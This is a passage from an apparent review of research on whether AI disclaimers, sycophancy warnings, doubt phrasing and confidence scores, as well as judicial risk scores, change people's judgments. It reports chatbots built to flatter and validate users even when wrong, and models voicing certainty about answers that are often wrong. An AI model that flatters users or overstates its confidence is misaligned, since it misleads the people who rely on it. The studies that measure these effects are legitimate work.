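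Three of the four groups saw a banner that stayed above the chat. The mildest read, "This chatbot is AI, not human". The next told users that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The most severe repeated this warning and added that this behaviour "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships" and on their well-being.

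After eight messages, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the conflict, and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows effects relative to the group that saw no banner, in Cohen's d with 95% confidence intervals. A helpful banner would make people less convinced that they were right and more willing to repair the conflict.

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
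|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice only | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery warning | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Flattery warning and harms | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both flattery warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance (d = −0.11), how objective people thought it was (−0.11) and their intention to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11).

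Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues publicly registered the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, d = 0.15. At that size, about 56% of the people who saw a banner would fall on the helpful side of the other group's average, instead of 50%. They would conclude that a banner did not meaningfully help only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 or more, which is a stricter test than looking for a non-significant result.

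Two of the six results clearly pass, both for willingness to repair the conflict. The upper limit of the interval is 0.14 for the AI notice and 0.09 for the most severe banner. The flattery warning could still have raised willingness by as much as 0.17. For belief in being right, the intervals allow benefits of up to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment therefore rules out anything close to a medium effect, but not a small one that might matter across millions of users.

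The title *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* is a little too strong. The flattery warnings lowered participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, nearly as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, but the two effects could easily be the same size. The title's claim is better supported for willingness to repair, which barely changed under the most severe banner even though trust fell.

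The study also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattering instructions, so nobody can tell how much the flattery influenced these participants, and therefore how much influence the banners could have removed.

These banners describe a chatbot's behaviour rather than a score, so some of the result probably does not carry over to scores. People like to hear that they were right, but a judge has no such stake in a defendant's score. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood. The banners did not change that feeling, and a risk score does not produce it. A warning about a score might therefore be more effective. But the flattery warnings tell users which way the chatbot is likely to err, and four of the five cautions in the Wisconsin notice do not do this for a score. Even with that advantage, the flattery warnings changed people's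 judgments little or not at all.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of a chatbot expressing doubt about individual answers. The researchers asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source, and most were also given answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that exactly half the answers were wrong.

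Kim and colleagues compared four groups. One group saw the AI's answers unaltered. In a second, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it was as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one.

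| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Searched the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |

Access to the AI made people less accurate, because they mostly stopped searching and half of its answers were wrong. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people recovered almost nine of the ten points of accuracy lost. A general warning helped much less in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where it recovered about a tenth of the loss while the AI was on.

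The AI expressed doubt at random, regardless of whether its answers were right, so the doubt could help people only by making them more cautious about an AI that was less accurate than they were, or by prompting them to check. Both seem to have happened. People in the first-person group searched the internet for 34.1% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. Eleven participants wrote that the AI's doubt led them to check its links, and thirteen wrote that it led them to do their own search.

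Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, because first-person doubt significantly affected agreement and accuracy and impersonal doubt did not. But when they compared the two wordings directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the AI that spoke in the first person (2.91 against 3.36 out of 5). The differences in agreement and accuracy between the two wordings may be due to chance.

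The comparison within each group points the other way. Impersonal doubt lowered agreement with an answer from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person doubt lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant. These results would fit together if first-person doubt made people warier of the whole system, including the answers without any doubt. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, 43.6% of the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with 32.8% of the impersonal group and 33.0% of the group that never saw any doubt. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise.

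These results allow a rough estimate of when random doubt stops being useful. First-person doubt raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If p is the share of right answers, doubt helps on balance when 8.4 × (1 − p) is greater than 3.0 × p, so p must be below about 74%. For impersonal doubt, with a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, the limit is about 57%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would make its users less accurate by expressing doubt at random. To help them, it would have to express doubt mainly when it was wrong.

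Of the 186 participants who saw the AI express doubt, 102 understood it as intended, as a sign that the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few had more cynical explanations, such as that the AI wanted to appear thoughtful or that the doubt would "absolve it of responsibility", and people who believe the latter have little reason to check the answer.

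### What people infer when a chatbot expresses no doubt

Expressing doubt about some answers changes how people read the others. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's replies to hard trivia questions, without the answers, and asked them to either rely on the reply or look the answer up later. When the reply began with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", people relied on it nearly 90% of the time. When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", about as often as on expressions of certainty.

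Users seem to treat a lack of doubt as confidence, which can mislead them when chatbots don't mention their doubts. Zhou and colleagues put 284 exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, and only 5% of the answers to plainly worded questions expressed any doubt or certainty. When the researchers asked the models to express their confidence, the answers the models gave with certainty were right only 53% of the time.

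When a chatbot sounds certain about a few wrong answers, people can perform worse even after it stops doing so. In a game of 50 rounds, with feedback after each, a chatbot expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and matched its wording to the truth in the rest. Players scored lower than those whose chatbot had been accurate throughout, including in the later rounds. But each version of the game had only 25 players.

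### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A model's words often leave out information it has about its own reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much is lost. For multiple-choice exam questions, they recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned to the options A to D, which avoids the problem of a model splitting its probability between words that mean the same thing. For trivia questions, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then showed people the models' answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

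The measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, little better than guessing.

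People's confidence in the answers was also badly calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. If people average 90% confidence in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap is 30 points. Among people who saw answers from GPT-3.5, the average gap was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error was overconfidence in the model.

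In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in long and short versions. People's confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long answer can therefore weaken the effect of a short sentence of doubt at its start.

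Participants saw these phrases paired with answers at random. To estimate what would happen if the phrases reflected the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" beside an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong for all three models, which a fixed notice cannot achieve. But no participant used a chatbot whose phrases were always informative, so the experiment can't show how people would respond once they had learned to trust the phrases.

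Even in this subset, people did not give more correct answers. Across both experiments, people who answered the multiple-choice questions were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, while the models alone were right 52% and 47% of the time. People chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with.

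Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, became more accurate when shown expressions of doubt that were entirely random. They could search the internet, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge of subjects such as physics and history. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that expressions of doubt improve decisions mainly when users can consult another source.

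### Doubt about single words and reasoning steps

An answer of several sentences can be reliable in some places and not in others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing this. They gave 192 Americans with university degrees eight medical questions from the collection that Kim and colleagues used. All participants saw the same answers from a version of GPT-4o, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could click on the cited links or use a search panel.

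A baseline group of 48 saw no indication of uncertainty, and three more groups of 48 saw one of the following displays:

- a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
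|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). By the earlier formula, these nearly equal increases cancel out when half of the answers are wrong, and accuracy indeed did not change. With an AI that was usually right, the same shading would have made people more accurate.

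A possible reason for the increase is that a model gives a high probability to most of the words it writes, even in a wrong answer. A paragraph with two red words and forty unmarked ones may look well supported, much as unmarked headlines look verified when fact-checkers mark others as false. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation. Bo and colleagues' highlighting also marked words by their probability, but it made people follow the chatbot less on the logic questions. The two studies used different tasks, and in the newer one users could hover over a word to see its probability and adjust how much was shaded. It is not yet possible to predict from the technique alone whether it will make people follow a chatbot more or less.

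People shown the diagram of reasoning steps agreed with the AI about as often as the baseline group did, but checked less outside it and more often named the AI as a source for their answer (74.3% against 67.5%). They were also less confident in their own answers (3.96 against 4.25 out of 5). One participant said checking was unnecessary because the tool had summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. But the diagram's percentages came from the same model that had written the answer, so people were using the model to check its own answer.

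Outside checking declined, but the study detected no drop in accuracy. With groups of 48, it could easily have missed a drop of a few points. The study also can't separate the effect of the displays' level of detail from the effects of the method and the graphics. The word shading came from the model's probabilities, while for the other two displays the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend using different methods because real products would do so too.

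### Doubt in real conversations

In all of these experiments, researchers paid the participants, and in most of them the researchers also chose the questions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users respond when a chatbot expresses doubt in ordinary use. They collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from two sets of conversations that people had shared or agreed to release. A language model classified each next message as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?"), or challenging it by disputing or correcting it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that contained a checkable claim.

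After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users checking the answer to users accepting it was 1.10 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. If 10 users checked for every 100 who accepted other answers, 11 would check for every 100 who accepted answers expressing uncertainty. The increases were larger after answers that suggested verification, at 1.23 times for checking and 1.24 times for challenging. Checking and challenging were also more common after answers with disclaimers.

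These correlations could overstate the effect of the words, because chatbots may express doubt mostly about hard questions, on which users would have pressed them anyway. They could also understate it, because the data leave out users who quietly opened a search engine, the response that mattered most in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Either way, the associations are small. Features of the answer, including doubt, disclaimers and links, predicted the user's next move only slightly better than chance (0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The topic and purpose of the conversation and how far it had gone were better predictors (0.592).

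Users often had little to check the answers against. Phrases invoking research, experts or other authorities appeared in 31.9% of the answers with checkable claims, but a web address appeared in only 1.33%. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. Still, if doubt helps mainly by sending people to other sources, an expression of doubt without a source leaves users to find one themselves.

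### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing these statements, chatbots were dropping one of the most common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by a team led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford, reports how often models told users they were not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers to health questions that included such a statement fell from 26.3% among 2022 models to 0.97% among 2025 models. For interpretations of medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Sharma tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and xAI on 500 health questions, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025).

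EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* explains that the count of disclaimers left out advice to consult a doctor. A chatbot that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but did not add that it was no doctor, would therefore have been counted as giving no disclaimer, even though the advice to call an ambulance is far more useful to that person. *Disclaimers and referral patterns for medical advice across urgency levels*, a newer evaluation by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, covers both disclaimers and referrals to medical care in cases of different urgency. That makes it a better basis for judging whether chatbots have become less careful.

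Sharma's team recommends that every medical answer carry a disclaimer, and that the disclaimer reflect the severity of the case and the type of question. The experiments offer little support for putting a disclaimer on every answer. The tested statement closest to "I am not a doctor" was "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect on trust or judgment. Varying the disclaimer with the case is more promising because it can give the user information, but none of these experiments tested this.

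Companies may have a commercial reason to drop disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, says that removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more. The experiments fit this explanation. Bo and colleagues' participants rated advice as less helpful when it came with the reminder, Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings about flattery made people less likely to return to the chatbot, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use a search engine that expressed doubt in the first person.

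Disclaimers could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and Zhou and colleagues found that raters tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. Training on such ratings would teach a model to leave out expressions of uncertainty.

The decline is some evidence against the view that disclaimers exist only to protect whoever issues them, because a company that cared only about liability would have little reason to drop them. But the audit counted only what the models wrote, and a company that removed disclaimers from its chatbot's answers could still rely on its terms of service or small print below the chat box.

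## Interviews, surveys and tests of what people take a score to mean

Most of the experiments so far measured what people decided after seeing a score or an answer. When a disclaimer didn't change their decisions, researchers often couldn't tell whether people had misunderstood it or had understood it and not acted on it. Interviews, surveys and comprehension tests examine what people understood. They are good at uncovering misreadings, but few also record what people do once they understand.

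### Four readings of "85% confident"

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. In hour-long sessions, they showed participants mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. The chatbot's confidence appeared as a label ("high" or "low"), as a percentage (85% or 30%) or in the wording of the answer.

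All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Some took 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that matched the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between these interpretations during a single interview.

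Users would have reason to act differently under each of these readings. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten separate statements and scores 85%. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, all ten statements are probably true. If it is the share of statements that are right, one or two are false and the user doesn't know which. If each statement has its own 85% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 20% of the time. If the score measures how closely the answer follows its source, an answer could score 100% while repeating the source's mistakes. Someone who takes the score to mean that the answer has already been checked has no reason to check it.

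Only a statement of what the figure means, not an accuracy warning next to it, could tell users which reading is correct. Confusion about the word "confidence" may also partly explain why participants in Li and colleagues' study trusted an AI less after learning that it was more accurate than its confidence figures implied.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed exact, though some found them vague because nobody had explained how the chatbot arrived at them. One interviewee read a low-confidence label as a kind of honesty, as the honesty explanation for ineffective disclaimers would predict. The interviewees expected to mind a mistake stated confidently far more than a correct answer stated hesitantly, and one said he would probably never use AI again after such a mistake.

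The eight young people's answers show that the word has no single obvious meaning. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but misreadings that turn up so often among eight people are unlikely to be rare.

### What a confidence label changes

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers included watering the plant every day and starting on 500 mg of the drug instead of 100 mg.

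They also randomly varied what appeared with the answer. Some people saw nothing extra and some saw source icons. The rest saw the chatbot's confidence as a label, a label in a speech bubble, a percentage, or a sentence alongside the source icons. The confidence was high for some people and low for others, whether or not the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again.

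Before they knew, people gave answers shown with high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and answers shown with low confidence 3.62 (d of about 0.17). In the same groups, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence display therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were very small. In the groups that saw percentages, high confidence was shown as 85% and low confidence as 30%. People who read those as chances of being right should have rated the answers much further apart, but Warren and colleagues found no sign that the gap was wider for percentages than for the other displays.

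The differences between types of display were just as small, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages, but percentages led to the lowest trust, slightly below plain labels (d = 0.13). People's stated preference for a display was a poor guide to how they responded to it, although lower trust is not a problem if a chatbot is unreliable.

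Once people knew the right answer, their trust no longer differed between displays and depended almost entirely on whether the chatbot had been right (d = 1.94). This is as expected, because a confidence label tells people nothing more about an answer they already know is wrong. The label should still affect trust in the next answer, since a chatbot that marked its mistake "low confidence" deserves more trust in future than one that marked it "high". Warren and colleagues found that trust fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points, against 0.41), but these people had tended to trust the chatbot more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall.

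People trusted the medical answers less than the gardening ones whatever the display (d = 0.25), and Warren and colleagues suggest that the higher stakes made people wary. But both the right and the wrong medical answers ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional, and the ordinary gardening and physics answers did not. The lower trust could be due to the topic, the disclaimer or both.

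The experiment was large enough to clearly show a medium-sized effect of any display. The more serious weakness, which Warren and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rated a single picture and had no decision to make. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without clearly changing how much it influenced people, so ratings like these are weak evidence that a display does or doesn't change use.

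### What people say they do

Warren and colleagues separately surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users about how they check answers. Only 39 said they never did and 14 that they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom, although 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about a health question.

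We know little about how often the 947 people who check "some of the time" do so, because the group could include both someone who looks up one answer in fifty and someone who looks up nine in ten. When Kim and colleagues recorded what people did with an AI's plain answers to difficult medical questions, participants searched the internet for only 19.1% of the answers.

Surveys that ask about trust can also be hard to interpret, because unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean that people failed to learn from a known flaw. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots. Of the users, 82% already knew that chatbots produce false but plausible statements. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had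 fallen a lot. People who expected errors from the start have no reason to change their level of trust, and one respondent gave this explanation.

Another respondent trusted a chatbot's information "100%" when it was acceptable to be wrong and 70% to 80% when it had to be right. An answer's chance of being right doesn't depend on how much the user needs it to be, so this person probably also uses "trust" to mean how sure they must be before relying on an answer. Asking people how much they trust a model therefore can't separate a change in what they believe from a change in the standard they apply.

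Self-reports are good evidence of which meanings people attach to a word, what they remember noticing and which reasons come to mind. They are poor evidence of how often people do something, and worse evidence of whether a score or a disclaimer influenced them, since people often can't observe that influence. Green and Chen's participants, for example, weighed risk more heavily after seeing a score but gave no sign of knowing they had done so.

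### What judges say about risk scores

For *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan sent an anonymous survey to all 161 circuit court judges in Virginia. Virginia had used a risk assessment statewide since 2002 to identify low-risk drug and property offenders whom a judge might spare from prison. Of the 85 judges who replied, about eight in ten said they were familiar with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and about a third said they usually did.

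Most Virginia judges seem to use the score, if their survey answers are taken at face value. But in the state's 2016 sentencing records, only 42% of the offenders whom the tool rated low-risk received an alternative sentence, and the rate ranged from 7% to 85% across individual judges. The survey and the records can both be accurate, because a judge can look at a score every time and seldom follow it. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match a judge's answers to that judge's sentences. The 76 judges who did not reply may also include many who ignore the tool.

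The judges' reasons had little to do with accuracy. Seven in ten rated the alternatives to prison in their area, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate. Garrett and Monahan found a substantial correlation between the treatment available in a district and the use of alternatives to jail there, which supports the judges' account. A judge can therefore understand a low-risk score and still not act on it because there is nowhere to send the offender.

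The judges had also received little help in understanding the score. New judges got two slides about it in a 26-slide training session. These explained what the tool was, that alternative sentences were possible for eligible offenders, and that following the recommendation was optional. As Garrett and Monahan describe them, the slides left out the most useful fact, what "low risk" means in numbers. In the state's 2012 check, 12% of low-risk drug offenders and 19% of low-risk larceny and fraud offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44% and 38% of the higher-risk offenders in those groups.

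DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. The tool, which Dane County's judges also used, scores people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing a court date and, separately, on their risk of a new arrest. It also flags those at risk of a violent offence. The judges tended to call it "one tool among many", which is close to the message of a use restriction. They had more trouble understanding what the numbers meant. DeMichele and colleagues conclude that judges need a realistic idea of what the tool predicts and how well.

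One judge said that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. The judge may have simply guessed, but 80% is how often at least one of them would be right if they made their mistakes independently, since both would be wrong in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. To be right 80% of the time, though, the judge would have to know which one to believe every time they disagreed, and people in the experiments described earlier were far from able to do that. Believing that discretion plus a score is better than either alone gives a judge a reason to keep overriding the score and still feel well informed by it.

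Another judge preferred to see how often people with a given score appear in court rather than how likely a defendant was to miss a court date. The two figures give the same information, as "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did in Vicente and Matute's experiment. The judge wanted the positive version to reinforce the link between score and outcome, which may give people confidence in the tool but doesn't help them understand its errors.

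Judges who liked the tool often said it was most useful for younger or less experienced colleagues, and that it confirmed decisions they had already reached. This resembles Davison's third-person effect. In WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019), Dane County judge Nicholas McNamara complains that some people treat a risk assessment like a working crystal ball. The same article describes court commissioner Brian Asmus deciding whether to require cash bail from a man with several pending charges. Asmus called it a "close call" and went along with the tool. By the earlier arithmetic, a score, or a disclaimer that weakens one, should make a difference in close calls.

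When judges explain what a score means, they may also leave out what they use it for. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage tensions in their work. In *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) criticises research on judges' attitudes for neglecting the laws, policies and procedures that determine how a judge can act on a score.

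### A tool that judges did not know they had

The clearest failure of understanding comes from Pennsylvania, which in 2020 introduced a tool that estimates whether a person will be reconvicted within three years of release. Critics had objected for years that the tool was racist and burdensome, and the state's sentencing commission responded by removing the most controversial parts. An earlier version showed judges the risk score and how it compared with other people's. The final version prints only "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a background report before sentencing.

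Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 of the state's criminal court judges. Only two said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. All but two revealed some misconception. Some thought the tool showed them risk scores, or that they had to do something to get the result, which appears automatically on a form judges routinely receive. Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. One didn't believe the county used such a tool, and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to find out.

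The Pennsylvania judges' statements are more credible than the Virginia judges' claim to consider the score, because several of the Pennsylvania judges were ashamed to go on record about not knowing the tool, and people rarely invent something that embarrasses them. A judge who can't find the result on the form has not been relying on it. The sample was small, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, but those who agreed were probably more interested in risk assessment than most. The commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

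The commission had added a statement disavowing any use of the tool to increase punishment. One judge said that because people know it is a risk tool, the words "Additional Information" may raise concern about how dangerous the defendant is. But the same words also appear for low-risk defendants, so a judge who made that inference would treat some of them as dangerous. The restriction on punishment would not correct this mistake, because it doesn't explain what the words mean.

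Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain why judges ignored the tool. Most of them favoured using data in some form, and some were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. Their most common complaint was that this tool was useless. None of the judges wanted to change how often they ordered reports. In many counties, the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Over half said they would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending or how the tool arrives at its result.

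Pennsylvania's commission hid the score from judges, which prevented misreading more thoroughly than any disclaimer could have. It also left judges with nothing they wanted to use. Neither over-reliance nor the restriction meant to prevent it mattered, because the judges never got as far as noticing either.

### Testing readers before the sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that people understand the disclaimers on genetic tests for disease risk that they buy without a doctor. Customers typically send in a saliva sample and receive a report on whether they carry certain gene variants linked to a disease. FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017), which followed an application by the company 23andMe, requires sellers to state that the test does not detect every relevant variant, that lifestyle and environment also affect risk,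 and that another company's test may give a different result. Sellers must also state that the test is not intended to diagnose a disease or to be used for medical decisions, such as whether to take a drug.

Sellers must then test whether people understand. They recruit participants of varied ages and education who have no experience with the product. The participants first go through a short educational module that defines the terms in the report. They take a comprehension test before and after seeing the material, with limited time to answer. The questions cover five concepts:

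- the test's limitations
- its purpose
- what the results mean
- what action is appropriate
- which other factors might affect the results

The pass mark is 90% correct answers for each concept, so a high score on the purpose of the test can't make up for a low one on its limitations. FDA may accept another standard for some concepts.

This is a much higher standard than anyone applied to the Wisconsin warnings. But even a product that passes can leave many customers with a misunderstanding. If 10% of participants misunderstand each of the five concepts and nobody misunderstands more than one, half of all participants have misunderstood something. If the mistakes are independent, about 41% have.

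A correct answer is also not the same as a correct sense of the risk. FDA requires sellers to publish an estimate of how much a variant changes the risk, where the evidence exists, using the formula

R ÷ (1 − R) = LR × p ÷ (1 − p).

A test result's likelihood ratio measures how much more common the result is among people who have a disease than among those who don't. Suppose that 1% of people develop a disease and a variant has a likelihood ratio of 5. The risk for a carrier is then about 4.8%, so more than 95 in 100 carriers will never develop it. FDA's minimum for saying that a variant affects risk is only a ratio reliably above 1. A customer could correctly answer that a report shows "increased risk" and still imagine a risk far above 4.8%.

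A pass also doesn't show what customers will do months later. Participants in the test have just read the educational module, know that questions are coming and may have no personal stake in the report. Customers are reading about their own genes, perhaps long after they read the explanations, and some may have a parent with the disease. Someone can know they should talk to a doctor and still change a medicine without doing so, or never book the appointment. The rule includes no follow-up of real customers to show how often this happens.

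As well as relying on people's understanding, FDA excluded some uses from the 2017 rule altogether, including prenatal testing and tests that predict how a person will respond to a drug. The rule also excluded cancer tests whose results might lead people to have surgery or other harmful treatment. In 2018 the agency allowed a test of cancer risk under a separate classification, which again states that the test does not determine a person's overall risk. FDA still uses the 2017 rule, and cleared a genetic risk test for coeliac disease under it in January 2025.

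### Knowing what a map means and using it

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with hurricane maps. The US National Hurricane Center publishes maps with a cone showing where the centre of a storm will probably go. The cone widens along the storm's path because forecasts are less certain further ahead, but many people think it shows the storm growing. The Center prints a note on the map saying that the cone does not show the storm's size.

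Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty (2018) studied the effect of explaining the conventions of hurricane forecast maps to viewers. Their title, *Explicit Versus Actionable Knowledge*, makes a distinction that also applies to scores. Explicit knowledge is being able to say that the cone doesn't show the storm's size, while actionable knowledge is using that fact when judging how much damage a town will suffer. A quiz can test explicit knowledge, but to test actionable knowledge, researchers have to ask viewers for a judgment about a town.

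What people understand a picture to mean may not match how they use it, because the picture can affect their judgments directly. *The Powerful Influence of Marks* examines hurricane forecast maps that replace the cone with a set of lines, each showing one possible path. People estimate more damage at a place that one of the lines crosses, even though the lines are just a sample of the possible paths. Alberto Cairo, a specialist in data graphics, told MIT Technology Review that clearer labels and legends could fix some misreadings of the hurricane map fairly easily, but that others would be harder to correct because people tend to interpret graphics literally.

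A risk score of 7 out of 10 may work the same way. A judge could correctly answer a question about deciles and still react to the 7 as if it meant a 70% risk. Participants in Green and Chen's study had passed a quiz about the algorithm before its scores seemed to change how they weighed risk.

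## Scores in everyday use in courts, child protection and lending

In most of the experiments so far, people saw a score for an hour or less, and nobody was harmed if they misused it. Judges and social workers use scores for years, often decide within minutes, and may be held responsible for what happens next. Researchers can rarely choose at random who sees a score in real cases, so most of them look for natural experiments, in which some outside change exposes similar cases to different conditions.

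### The same score with and without a recommendation

In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, describes the case, and gets a bail decision within a few minutes. From March 2011, the officer could also report the defendant's risk level from a new version of the state's checklist, which gave points for factors such as missed court dates, earlier convictions and pending cases. Defendants with 0 to 5 points were "low" risk, those with 6 to 13 "moderate" and those with 14 to 24 "high". The judge heard the level but not the points.

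In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score in about 131,000 cases up to June 2013.

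Before the law, judges gave lenient bail (release with no money required) to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Something that affected all defendants alike, such as a crowded jail, can't explain this difference.

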